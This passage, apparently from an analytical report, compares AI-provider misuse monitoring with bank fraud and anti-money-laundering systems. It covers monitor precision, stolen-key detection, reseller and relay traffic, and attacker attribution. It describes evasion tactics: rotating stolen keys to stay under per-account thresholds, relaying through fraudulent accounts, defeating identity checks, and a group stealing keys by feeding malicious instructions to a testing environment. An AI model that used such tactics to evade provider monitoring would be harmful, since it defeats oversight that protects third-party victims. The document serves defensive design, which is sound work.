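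This version blocks slightly too few payments, because the bank loses the $10 only if it blocks a genuine payment. The exact rule is p × L > (1 − p) × C. For the $400 payment, the exact rule lowers the threshold from 2.5 percent to about 2.4 percent, so the shortcut makes little difference when fraud is unlikely.

The rule requires real probabilities, which many models do not produce. A model trained on equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments greatly overestimates how common fraud is. If the true rate is 0.2 percent, a score of 95 percent from such a model means a real probability of about 4 percent. The model may still rank payments correctly, but the bank has to convert the scores to real probabilities before comparing costs.

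Dal Pozzolo and colleagues object that training a model to minimise losses can produce more alerts than investigators have time to check, because such methods usually treat a missed fraud as far more expensive than a false alarm. In their main tests, investigators could check 100 cards a day, so the researchers judged each model mainly by how many of those 100 cards were fraudulent, rather than by how well it ranked every payment. A model trained only on investigators' recent findings had by far the worst AUC, a measure of overall ranking, yet its top alerts were more precise than those of a model trained on much larger but older data.

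An AI provider could also judge a monitor by the cases its reviewers have time to read. The cost rule is harder to apply, because the provider seldom knows the size of the loss, L. That loss falls on someone else, such as a hospital whose patient records are stolen or a company that loses its trade secrets. A provider that counted only its own costs would intervene too rarely, since it loses revenue when it blocks a customer but may lose nothing when an agent steals from a third party.

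Stolen data is also harder to recover than stolen money. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the part of the US Treasury that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity. Its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) covers a programme that helps victims of online fraud recover their money. Victims reported $362.6 million to the programme that year. FinCEN's partners froze half of it and returned $95.5 million. Nobody can freeze a copied database in the same way, which is a reason to intervene earlier.

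Even without exact figures, the rule can guide a provider's choice of response. A small probability of serious harm can justify a human review but not a ban, because a review does little harm to an innocent user beyond some loss of privacy.

### Late labels, biased labels and changing fraud

A bank needs payments labelled as fraudulent or genuine to train a card-fraud model. Investigators check some payments and label them within a day or so. The bank learns of other frauds when cardholders read their statements and dispute a charge. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the bank assumes it was genuine.

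*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured these delays in a real system. One percent of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30 percent within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. More than 90 percent of the accounts had at least one further transaction within a day, so more evidence often arrived before the card was blocked. A bank can use those later transactions to reconsider a payment that at first looked harmless. Similarly, an AI provider can rescore an early request after seeing what the agent did next.

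Late labels cause more trouble when behaviour is changing, which researchers call concept drift. Customers spend differently during holidays, and criminals look for new methods. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, comparing a model trained on the latest week of payments with one trained on data a week older. The model with recent data did better, but no bank could build it because it would need every payment to be correctly labelled immediately.

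The labels that arrive quickly are biased because investigators check only the payments that the system scores as most suspicious. These labels help distinguish one suspicious payment from another, but they provide little information about ordinary payments or frauds that received low scores. A model trained only on them could keep missing the same kind of fraud.

Statisticians often correct this kind of bias by giving each example a weight:

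weight = P(checked) ÷ P(checked | this payment)

One correction gives payments more weight the less likely they were to be checked. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this, the alerts became less precise. The payments most likely to be checked were also the most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction reduced the weight of the best examples of fraud. The same method worked in a control experiment that selected payments at random from those above €500, regardless of suspicion.

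The researchers got more precise alerts by averaging the scores of two models than by training one model on all the data together. One model learned only from investigators' recent findings, and the other learned from older payments with complete labels. The researchers also joined payments from two separate months to imitate a sudden change in behaviour. The combined system lost 7.7 percent of its precision after the change, while the model that relied on the older labels lost 12.5 percent.

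Investigators could also check some payments because the results would help train the model. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) tests ways of choosing these payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubt this would work in practice, because every check on a probably genuine payment leaves a riskier one unchecked, and they expect investigators to ignore such requests.

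A bank can also detect fraud without labelled examples. Bolton and Hand worked on methods that profile customers and look for unusual behaviour. These can find a new kind of fraud before anyone has labelled an example, but unusual payments are often genuine.

AI providers have less evidence than banks that unflagged activity was legitimate. A bank can reasonably assume that a payment was genuine if the cardholder has not complained after a month, but the victim of an attack carried out with an AI agent may never contact the agent's provider. If the provider trained its monitor on unflagged sessions as examples of permitted use, the monitor would learn to let through attacks like the ones the provider had missed.

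Reading a random sample of sessions would avoid the bias but would find almost no misuse. If one session in 100,000 were misuse, a provider that read 10,000 sessions would have about a 10 percent chance of finding a case. The provider would do better to draw more of its sample from sessions with middling scores and keep a smaller random sample from the rest. Reports from victims are especially valuable because they can reveal attacks that the monitor scored as harmless.

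Drift may also be faster. A new model can change legitimate customers' behavior within days, and attackers adopt new models quickly too, as MiniMax did in its distillation campaign. A provider would therefore need to retest its monitors after every major release, even if nobody had changed them.

### How many money-laundering reports investigators use

Money-laundering monitoring also begins with software that flags unusual activity. Bank employees review the alerts and decide which ones to report. In the United States, a bank must generally file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN if it identifies a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. Police, tax investigators and other agencies can then search FinCEN's database.

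The most complete figures on this process cover 2017 and come from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, which surveyed 19 large banks. The institute represents banks and has campaigned for changes to the rules, so it has an interest in showing that the system is inefficient. Newer official figures cover the reports and their use, but not the alerts that led to them.

| Measure | Figure | Period | Who produced it |
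|---|---:|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed by 19 banks | About 16 million | 2017 | Bank Policy Institute |
| Suspicious activity reports those banks filed | Over 640,000 | 2017 | Bank Policy Institute |
| Share of reports that led to a follow-up inquiry | 4% (median bank) | 2017 | Bank Policy Institute |
| Suspicious activity reports filed nationally | 4.8 million | Fiscal 2025 | FinCEN |
| Searches of FinCEN's database | 63.9 million | Fiscal 2025 | FinCEN |
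| Tax agency's criminal investigations that began with a filing | 11.7% | Fiscal 2025 | US tax agency, published by FinCEN |

The 19 banks reviewed about 25 alerts for every report they filed. If 4 percent of all their reports led to an inquiry, that was roughly one inquiry for every 600 alerts. This estimate is rough because the 4 percent is a median and comes only from banks that kept such records. Counting inquiries also understates how many reports were useful, since an investigator can read a report in the database without contacting the bank.

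The official figures make the system look more productive, partly because they count cases in which a report existed, whether or not it helped the investigation. In fiscal 2025, 88.6 percent of the criminal cases opened by the IRS, the US tax agency, involved a main subject on whom someone had filed at least one report. These reports include routine ones on large cash transactions, which banks must file whether or not anything looks suspicious. Far fewer cases began with a report.

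The share of investigations with a report is similar to recall, and banks can raise it by reporting more people, even if most of the additional reports are useless. The share of reports that help an investigation is closer to precision. For five of its programmes, the FBI counted about 20,000 suspicious activity reports on the subjects of its investigations in fiscal 2025, equivalent to about 0.4 percent of the reports filed that year. The share of reports that help an investigation is probably higher, because other agencies also use the database and a report may become useful years later.

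FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of its search tool, and 91 percent of those who search the data called it valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN cautions that the low response rate may make the results less useful. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that such figures measure whether officials like having the data, not whether it works.

Better evidence is scarce because the agencies that use the reports seldom record what became of them. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that FinCEN therefore could not tell banks how useful their reports were. A 2021 law requires the Justice Department to publish annual statistics on how the reports are used.

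AI providers have the same difficulty when they pass a case to the police. They may never learn whether they identified a criminal or misjudged a researcher, so they can't use the outcome to improve their monitors. A provider could at least ask the agency for the result of each referral and record it, as card issuers ask cardholders. A count of referrals alone wouldn't show how often the provider was right.

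### Why banks report too much

Banks often file reports to protect themselves, a habit known as defensive reporting, because failing to report a launderer can get them into serious trouble while an unnecessary report takes only staff time. FinCEN issued more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025 for breaches of the reporting law and related rules.

Court (2026) told the US House of Representatives that government examiners insist on exhaustive documentation and do not reward banks for useful intelligence. Examiners criticised one bank's paperwork on work that law enforcement had praised.

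Unnecessary reports also take up investigators' time. *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, from the law firm Adams & Reese, says that many reports described unusual but lawful behaviour and that filings often left out information investigators needed. Reports also take a long time to file. In a Bank Policy Institute survey cited by Consumer Finance Monitor, the average was 21.41 hours, about ten times FinCEN's estimate.

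Treasury officials have acknowledged that the perceived duty to file a suspicious activity report in every borderline case had "flooded the system with noise", PYMNTS reports. In October 2025, FinCEN and banking regulators clarified that a series of cash deposits just below the $10,000 reporting limit does not require such a report unless the bank has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the limit. FinCEN has since proposed new rules for banks' monitoring programmes. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*, FinCEN acknowledges in the proposal that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction.

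Investigators reasonably oppose deep cuts in suspicious activity reports, because a report that looks worthless to the bank may provide a connection they need in a case the bank knows nothing about. GAO reported in 2020 that doubling the dollar thresholds would have reduced these reports by 21 percent in 2018. Law enforcement agencies feared that losing this information would harm their investigations.

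AI may soon make the volume problem worse. A specialist quoted in Thomson Reuters' *AI-driven SARs* expects agents to help banks file more reports, but not necessarily better ones. Making reports easier to draft doesn't reduce the penalty banks face for missing a case.

The same incentives could easily arise at AI companies. If a government required providers to report suspicious sessions and punished them only for failing to report, they would have a strong incentive to report penetration testers and security students. Each unnecessary report would also give the government a customer's prompts. A better rule would require providers to have a reason to suspect harm beyond the presence of a dual-use technique, and would require the receiving agency to tell them which reports were useful.

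### What a bank may tell the customer

US law prohibits a bank from telling customers that it has reported them. The rule is meant to avoid alerting suspects and to protect the people who file reports. But many banks became so cautious that they told customers almost nothing, even when closing their accounts.

In September 2026, FinCEN and four banking regulators clarified how much banks can tell customers. Under FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), a bank must not reveal that a report exists, but it may discuss the facts behind it. The bank may ask about a payment's purpose, discuss its date, amount and recipient, and tell the customer that it is closing the account because of suspected fraud. It may do so even if the customer could guess from the conversation that the bank has filed a report.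 Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026) notes that some banks had probably thought they could say less.

The agencies removed a common reason for refusing to explain account closures, but they did not require banks to explain them.

This distinction would also work well for AI providers, although the banking law does not apply to them. A provider could tell a customer which activity led to a ban and which policy it broke, without revealing how the monitor works or whether the police are involved. With that information, the agricultural business that had to guess why Anthropic banned it could have corrected a misunderstanding.

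A provider may still need to wait before explaining if it is mapping a network of accounts, because an early message to one operator could warn the others. That reason largely disappears once the provider has banned the whole network.

### Legal protection for banks that share information

A criminal may steal money from a customer of one bank and move it through an account at another, so neither bank has all the evidence. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 US security law, lets financial institutions share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Its safe harbour protects them from being sued over the disclosure if they follow the rules.

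Both institutions have to register with FinCEN, and the recipient may use the information only to combat money laundering and related crime. Neither may share a suspicious activity report or reveal that one exists. The sender does not need to know that the information concerns one of the recipient's customers, according to *Notification* (2026) from the OCC, one of the main US banking regulators. A bank can therefore warn other banks before it knows which ones the criminals use.

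On 12 June 2026, FinCEN issued guidance that explicitly extends this protection to suspected fraud. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (2026) reports that a bank no longer needs to find laundered proceeds before sharing its suspicions. The guidance lists transaction records, security-camera footage, IP addresses, device identifiers and patterns of behaviour as examples of what banks can exchange.

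The protection is not certain to hold. Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who spent more than 30 years at the OCC, told American Banker that the law itself covers money laundering and terrorist financing, not fraud. No court has tested FinCEN's broader reading, and a later administration could withdraw it. Banks have asked Congress to put the protection into law.

Use of the system was already growing before this guidance. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) counted 48,223 suspicious activity reports that mentioned information sharing under Section 314(b). The following year there were more than 65,480, up about 36 percent, but these were still only about 1.4 percent of all suspicious activity reports. The number of registered institutions grew from about 6,100 to 7,200, while the number that mentioned such sharing in their reports stayed at about 1,690. Legal permission alone evidently does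 not lead every institution to participate actively.

AI companies also see only parts of some operations, but Section 314(b) does not protect them when they share information because it covers only financial institutions. A similar law for AI providers would need to state clearly which misuse it covers, or cautious lawyers might advise against sharing, as they did at banks. It would also need a way to withdraw mistaken warnings. Without one, a security firm wrongly flagged by one provider could lose access to all the strongest models, because few companies offer them.

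## When the account holder is not the person using the agent

Before a provider warns anyone else about an account, it needs to know who was using it. A thief may have copied the account's API key or a session token, the string that keeps a browser or program logged in. The account may belong to a reseller, a service that passes other people's requests to a model through accounts it controls. Or someone may have opened the account with invented details or another person's documents. These cases overlap, because resellers buy stolen keys and open accounts in false names.

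### Attacks on someone else's key

Criminals find many keys that customers have accidentally exposed, for example in public code or published apps, and steal others through break-ins or malware. According to Anthropic, they can sell a stolen key, use it to get computing power at the owner's expense, and hide their identity, since their activity appears in the log as the owner's.

In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The campaign, which Anthropic labels GTG-50029, ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The activist's software checked which keys worked and rotated requests among them, so each key carried only part of the attack, mixed in with its owner's normal traffic. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist broke into at least 14 of them.

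The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys in several of their break-ins and used one key for roughly three weeks. During that time, they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform, kept attacking a non-profit they had already breached, and worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

A Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, stole keys from an AI vendor's automated testing environment by feeding it malicious instructions. The environment held keys for several providers. The group's software switched to the stolen keys automatically, and the group kept attacking the vendor while also attacking unrelated targets. It then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days. The group was looking for a way into an unreleased Claude model but did not find one.

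An attack on a company using the company's own key is especially easy to misread. Companies often test their own defences, so a provider might take a match between the account holder and the target as a sign of permission. In this case, the two matched because someone else was using the vendor's key to attack it. The match supports a claim of authorisation only if the provider also has good reason to think the account holder is the one using the key.

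### Resellers and the people behind them

Some people use resellers because they are cheap, and others because Anthropic does not offer Claude in their country. On the same afternoon, different people might use one reseller account for a student's homework, a company's code and an attempted hack.

Even when a provider knows that access is being resold, it can be hard to tell the people involved apart. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, so the requests never reached Anthropic. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

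Suppose a designer with a Claude account signs up for this offer, and a second reseller buys the stolen login. When one of the second reseller's customers sends a request, nothing in it points to GTG-50021. Anthropic's log contains the designer's account details, probably the reseller's network address, and a prompt from the customer, who may believe the access is legitimate.

The company behind a reseller may also want its customers' exchanges with the models as training data. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to it. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as evidence that MiniMax wanted to collect the exchanges for training. The inference is reasonable but circumstantial, and customers could not have known about any such purpose.

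Agent software often resends the full conversation history with every call, so a provider could partly sort a reseller's traffic by conversation. If a request under account 17 begins with the whole of a recent request under account 4, the two almost certainly belong to the same conversation, even though the reseller switched accounts. The match has to extend beyond the standing instructions, because everyone who uses the same product may share those.

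This method fails if the reseller's software rewrites or shortens the history. It identifies conversations rather than people, so a user who starts a new conversation looks like a new person unless a detail such as a username in a folder path links it to the earlier one. But it would let a provider block one harmful conversation without treating everyone else on the account as complicit.

### People who did not know they were using Claude

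In the relay cases, the people whose requests reached Claude had chosen a different company's model. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as Kimi's. It also saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models.

In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That is an average of about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day. If the accounts carried little other traffic, each would have looked like one person's occasional use, and a per-account volume limit would have caught none of them.

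According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did much the same to some users of coding tools such as Claude Code. DeepSeek identified these users by strings in their requests and forwarded selected requests to Claude Opus. Anthropic attributes more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, but does not say how many came from forwarded customer requests.

The relayed requests ranged from ordinary office work to surveillance. An engineer used what appeared to be Kimi to build an internal system for a Chinese state-owned company. Another Kimi user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with China's military, uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. An employee used DeepSeek to analyse a technology company's internal documents. Other DeepSeek users were engineers building a tool for a city police bureau to compare people's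 movements with police records.

An investigator has to judge the accounts and the requests separately. On Anthropic's evidence, Moonshot was responsible for sending requests through fraudulent accounts, and the surveillance user for asking about the person in the footage. A Kimi user in China had not tried to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and the surveillance request does not show that Moonshot took part in surveillance.

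Once Anthropic bans the accounts, Moonshot loses access to Claude, but the surveillance user can presumably keep using Kimi, which they meant to use in the first place.

Anthropic says the Chinese company Xiaomi saved its users' conversations and replayed them through Claude later. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi passed Claude's answers back to the users. The times in Anthropic's log therefore show when Xiaomi replayed the conversations, and an investigator who used them to estimate the users' working hours and time zone would be measuring Xiaomi's schedule instead. In a live relay, the times do reflect when the users were active, but the network addresses are not theirs.

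The public evidence for the relays comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic's logs can contain the forwarded conversations, but not what Moonshot's customers saw, because Moonshot displayed the answers on its own service. Anthropic describes the forwarding as silent, which suggests that customers were not told, but it also says it does not know whether Moonshot told them.

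Neither company publicly gave its side in the first days after the accusation. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, cites a Bloomberg report of 11 September in which Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not answer a question sent outside office hours. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* then reported that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies. Stan (2026) writes in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that officials had questioned staff at both, and that neither had commented publicly by 22 September. The investigation suggests that the regulator took the accusation seriously, but does not confirm that the accusation is true.

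### Telling a thief from the owner

Unlike a reseller's account, an account with a stolen key usually has a record of the owner's normal use. The provider can compare new activity with that record, as card-fraud systems do. Anthropic says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts connected to proxy services, but it has not published how well this works on stolen keys.

Each sign of theft also has innocent explanations.

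| What changes | Possible sign of theft | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A translation company's key is used to test passwords | The company has hired a security tester |
| Hours | Requests arrive when the office is always closed | Someone has scheduled an overnight job |
| Tools | An unfamiliar set of tools and instructions appears | A developer has switched to new software |
| Addresses | Requests come from a hosting company the owner has never used | The owner has moved to a new cloud service |
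| Volume | Traffic triples in a day | The owner has launched a product |

Volume is the easiest of these to measure. A provider can express a change in terms of how much the account normally varies:

change = (today's requests − usual daily average) ÷ usual standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far a typical day falls from the average. Suppose a small company averages 200 requests a day with a standard deviation of 40, and a thief uses its key to add 400 requests in one day. The change is 400 ÷ 40 = 10 standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be chance. If the key belongs to a large company that averages 200,000 requests a day with a standard deviation of 20,000, the same 400 requests are only 0.02 standard deviations. A thief can also avoid notice when using small companies' keys by rotating among them, as GTG-50029 did. If the 400 requests are split evenly across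 20 such keys, each carries 20 extra requests, or half a standard deviation.

To find the thief in the large company's traffic, the provider has to divide the traffic into streams, for example by grouping requests that share an address, a set of tools and standing instructions. The thief's 400 requests may then form a stream that is new to the account, however busy its other streams are.

But large customers start new streams all the time. Suppose 200,000 new streams appear on a provider's business accounts in a month, and thieves started 50 of them. The table shows how precision improves as the provider requires more signs before it raises an alarm.

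| What triggers an alarm | Thieves flagged | Legitimate streams flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any new stream | 50 | about 200,000 | 0.025% |
| A new stream that uses hacking tools | 40 | 2,000 | 2% |
| The same, from an address new to the account | 36 | 100 | 26% |

In these invented figures, 1 percent of legitimate new streams use hacking tools, and 5 percent of those come from a new address. The 5 percent is probably much too low, because a company that hires a penetration tester gets the hacking tools and the new address together. With a higher figure, fewer than 26 percent of alarms would be correct. Even at 26 percent, nearly three in four alarms would be wrong. That is accurate enough to justify asking the owner, but not for the provider to cancel keys automatically.

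Some owners have no stable pattern of use to compare new activity with. The testing environment that GTG-50020 stole from belonged to an AI vendor, and companies that evaluate models may send them all kinds of tasks at any hour, including hacking exercises. A new account has no history. A thief who works through malware on the owner's computer may also have the same address and software as the owner.

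Slow detection can make the comparison less reliable. If the monitor recalculates the usual pattern every day from recent traffic, the traffic of a thief who keeps a key for three weeks gradually becomes part of that pattern. The provider can reduce this problem by also comparing new traffic with traffic from several months earlier, but an honest customer whose business has changed would then trigger more false alarms.

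A thief who rotates among stolen keys leaves a trace across accounts. If requests made with the keys of five unrelated companies all start to contain the same unfamiliar instructions in the same week, or to come from the same new address, coincidence is unlikely. The methods for linking accounts can therefore catch a thief whose traffic on each account is too small to notice.

### Removing the thief and keeping the customer

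Banning the account stops the thief from using that key, but a thief with a supply of keys can switch to another within minutes. The owner can't recover so easily, and if they have built a product on the model, the ban takes it offline for all its customers. The ban may also make the theft harder to investigate. In the case described on Hacker News, the banned organisation's administrators could no longer see its usage, where an owner would look for requests that nobody in the company had sent.

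Cancelling the stolen key and issuing a new one, known as key rotation, does less damage. The owner's software stops working only until someone installs the new key, though this can take time if several products share one key. Rotation works well if the thief merely copied the key from somewhere public.

Resetting credentials fails if the thief still has access to the owner's systems. Anthropic describes malware that stayed on victims' devices and sent criminals each new session after a reset. The ShinyHunters affiliates created new keys and other credentials inside victims' accounts to keep their access after the old ones were cancelled. The owner therefore needs to clean the infected device before installing a new key, then cancel every key and session that nobody in the company recognises.

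Warning the owner is often the quickest way to settle an uncertain case, because the owner knows whether the company has hired a tester or moved to a new cloud service. The warning should go to more than one contact, since a thief who controls the owner's device may also be able to read and delete the owner's email.

A dishonest account holder could also answer the warning by claiming that someone stole the key. The provider can test this claim by cancelling the key and issuing a new one. If the suspicious traffic stops while the owner's normal work continues under the new key, theft is the more likely explanation. If both resume together, either the thief still has access or the account holder was lying. The test alone can't distinguish these two possibilities, but the provider could then compare devices and addresses.

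Scoped keys limit the damage before anyone notices a theft. A scoped key works only under conditions the owner sets in advance, such as a particular model, a range of network addresses or a maximum daily spend. The activist in GTG-50029 could not have used a copied key that worked only from the company's own servers. Giving each product its own key also makes normal use of each key less varied, so a change is easier to notice.

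These limits have drawbacks too. An address restriction can lock out an employee who is travelling, and it doesn't stop a thief who works from inside the company's network. A spending cap limits the owner's bill, but once the thief reaches the cap, the owner's product stops working too. A key's scope can't control what a customer's tools do on other machines.

### Identity checks and their limits

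Identity checks work better against accounts opened in false names than against stolen keys, because an operator with thousands of disposable accounts would need thousands of convincing identities. When only suspicious accounts are checked, as with Anthropic's checks for resale and unsupported countries, most customers never have to submit documents. But an honest customer whose connection passes through a suspicious proxy may have to submit them, and can lose the account if the check wrongly rejects them.

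When an API key is stolen, an identity check can falsely reassure the provider. The real account holder passes the check, and if the provider then closes the case, the thief can keep using the key under a name the provider now trusts more than before. The provider should therefore also replace the key and ask the account holder about the specific activity that raised suspicion.

Criminals can also defeat identity checks. GTG-50020 built a system that automatically opened accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, passed their identity checks, and kept the verified accounts for later use. The group also sent victims to fake verification pages connected to the real service. The victims completed a genuine check with their own documents, while the group captured both the documents and the verified session.

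Anthropic does not say that the group used either method to open Claude accounts, but both would threaten any provider that relies on a single check. A successful check is good evidence that a real person presented documents at that moment, but much weaker evidence of who directs the agent a month later. The name on the documents may also belong to another victim.

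## From a cluster of accounts to a named actor

Suppose investigators have linked twelve accounts through shared proxies and instructions, and have checked that none of them runs on a stolen key. They can ban all twelve without knowing who is behind them. But a company whose files were stolen will want to know who has them, and a government needs to identify a person or organization before it can bring charges or impose sanctions.

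### Four answers to one question

Several parties may share responsibility for one operation. A student may type the instructions, a security company may employ the student, and a ministry may pay the company. Attribution therefore proceeds in steps, each of which needs different evidence.

| Rung | What investigators ask | Useful evidence | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Which accounts and sessions belong to the operation? | Payment cards, addresses, reused instructions | Blaming the owner of a stolen key |
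| Person | Who typed the instructions? | Aliases, language, personal details | Believing an invented identity |
| Organisation | Whom does that person work for or with? | Internal documents, private tools, messages from a manager | Blaming a former employer |
| State sponsor | Did a government order, pay for or receive the work? | Tasks from officials, contracts, named recipients | Assuming that whoever benefits gave the order |

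Investigators sometimes identify the state behind an attack before they identify the unit or the individuals responsible. In January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion, an attack called WhisperGate hit Ukrainian government systems. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) recounts that security companies agreed that Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, was responsible, but disagreed about which part of it. ESET attributed the attack to Sandworm, the hackers of GRU Unit 74455. CrowdStrike saw a resemblance to Sandworm's earlier work, while Microsoft tracked the attackers as a separate group. In September 2024, US prosecutors unsealed charges against five members of another unit, 29155, and a young Russian civilian. The following year, the news outlet The Insider reported that the civilian's father had done the work instead, so the identity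 of one of the people involved was still in dispute after the indictment.

In other cases, a developer can identify the operator but not who hired it. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites' political slant varied by audience, which suggested that the agency was selling influence to paying clients. Their coverage of the Democratic Republic of Congo typically supported its government, and Anthropic suspected that at least one client had a stake in the country's conflict with Rwanda. Anthropic could not confirm who the clients were and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

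*Honing Cyber Attribution* warns that governments can hide their part in an attack by delegating it to people outside the state. Proof that a private company carried out an operation therefore doesn't rule out a state sponsor.

### How investigators build a case

Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* describes attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty on three levels, rather than a technical problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. On the tactical level, investigators work out how the intrusion happened. On the operational level, they ask what the attackers were trying to do and what kind of group could have done it. On the strategic level, they ask who is responsible and why. Findings on one level raise questions on another. If a list of targets looks like the work of an intelligence service, for example, engineers can compare the attackers' servers with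 those of known state groups. The result depends partly on how much time and skill the investigators have.

The Diamond Model helps investigators organise what they find. Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013), in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, describe every event in an intrusion by four features, drawn as the corners of a diamond:

- the adversary, who carries out or orders the attack;
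- the infrastructure, such as servers, proxies and accounts;
- the capability, meaning the tools and techniques;
- the victim.

Investigators start from one part of an attack that they know, such as the victim, and use it to find the other parts, a step called pivoting. Suppose a hospital reports a break-in. The provider searches its logs for the hospital's network addresses and finds three accounts, all of which connect through the same rented server. A search for that server turns up two more accounts, which are attacking a bank. All five accounts use the same modified password tool, so the provider searches for that next. Throughout these searches, the provider may not know who the attacker is.

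The model also distinguishes the adversary's operator, who conducts the attack, from its customer, who benefits from it. The customer may be the operator, the operator's employer or the sponsor.

Until investigators know who is behind a cluster, they give it a provisional name, so that they can merge or split clusters without having accused anyone. Microsoft first called the WhisperGate attackers DEV-0586 and renamed them Cadet Blizzard in April 2023, when it associated them with the GRU. Anthropic uses numbers with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". These numbers may not be entirely neutral, because every group that Anthropic places in China in its September report has a number beginning with 1.

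Different companies often give the same group different names. Adamov and Carlsson list about a dozen for the hackers of Unit 29155, including Ember Bear and UAC-0056. The names differ partly because of branding, but also because each company has different evidence and may draw the group's boundaries differently. Two names can therefore refer to groups that overlap without being identical.

Once investigators suspect someone, they tend to notice evidence that fits. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to counter this. Investigators list every plausible explanation, then check each piece of evidence against all of them. They look mainly for evidence that would be expected under one explanation but surprising under another. Russian-language instructions do little to distinguish a Russian spy from a Russian criminal, because either could be expected to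 write them.

Bayes' rule expresses the same idea in numbers. For two explanations, A and B:

odds of A over B after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | A) ÷ P(evidence | B)

If the evidence is equally likely under both explanations, the last two terms cancel and the odds stay the same, however striking the evidence looks.

Investigators then state how confident they are. US intelligence agencies generally reserve "high confidence" for judgements that rest on good information, often from several sources. "Moderate confidence" means the information is credible but not well enough corroborated, and "low confidence" means it is thin or doubtful. Confidence is different from probability. An analyst may think there is a 70 percent chance that a contractor ran an operation but have low confidence in that figure because it rests on one document.

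Confidence can differ between steps of attribution in the same case. Anthropic had high confidence that two groups of accounts monitoring Chinese dissidents belonged to one actor, but only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor for government clients. Anthropic's September report does not define these levels, so readers can't tell whether they match those of the intelligence agencies.

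### Evidence planted to mislead

Attackers sometimes leave a false flag, which is evidence meant to incriminate someone else. For example, the WhisperGate attackers posed as Polish hackers in messages on Ukrainian government websites.

A more elaborate example is Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted computer systems at the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Some early evidence pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. The malware contained a hidden record of the tools used to build it, which matched the record in a program Lazarus had used. North Korea also seemed a plausible suspect in an attack on South Korea.

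Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then compared the record with the malware's code and found that the tools listed in the record could not have produced that code, so someone must have copied the record from the Lazarus program. The attackers were from Sandworm. According to Adamov and Carlsson, mistakes such as reusing infrastructure revealed who they were.

A clue can be much weaker evidence if other groups may have planted it. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of Lazarus's programs contain this record and only one in 10,000 programs by other groups matches it by chance. A match then multiplies the odds that a program is Lazarus's by 0.5 ÷ 0.0001 = 5,000. But if 2 percent of other groups' programs contain a deliberate copy, a match multiplies the odds by only about 25, which makes it 200 times weaker as evidence.

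An attacker can copy a record in a file within minutes, but building an entire operation on separate servers, with separate tools and habits, takes much more work. Investigators therefore give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, and check whether clues that are easier to fake agree with it. A forged clue can still be informative, because it shows that the attacker knew another group's work and wanted someone to blame that group.

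### What operators reveal to the model

A victim's logs record what an agent did. The provider's logs may also include the operator's reasons, because operators have to describe their work to get useful help, and many describe far more than the task requires.

Anthropic found three Iranian influence operations whose operators hid their location with virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers. But the operators repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and roles. Their documents carried official branding, and public sources confirmed who some of them were. This evidence supported attribution at the organisation level because it connected particular people to named state propaganda bodies.

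Operators may also name their customer in the instructions they give a model. In a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, one operator gave Claude a standing document that listed senior United Arab Emirates officials as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic linked the operation with high confidence to UAE government officials. A list of recipients is better evidence of sponsorship than a political message that suits a government, although a contractor could write such a list before anyone had agreed to pay.

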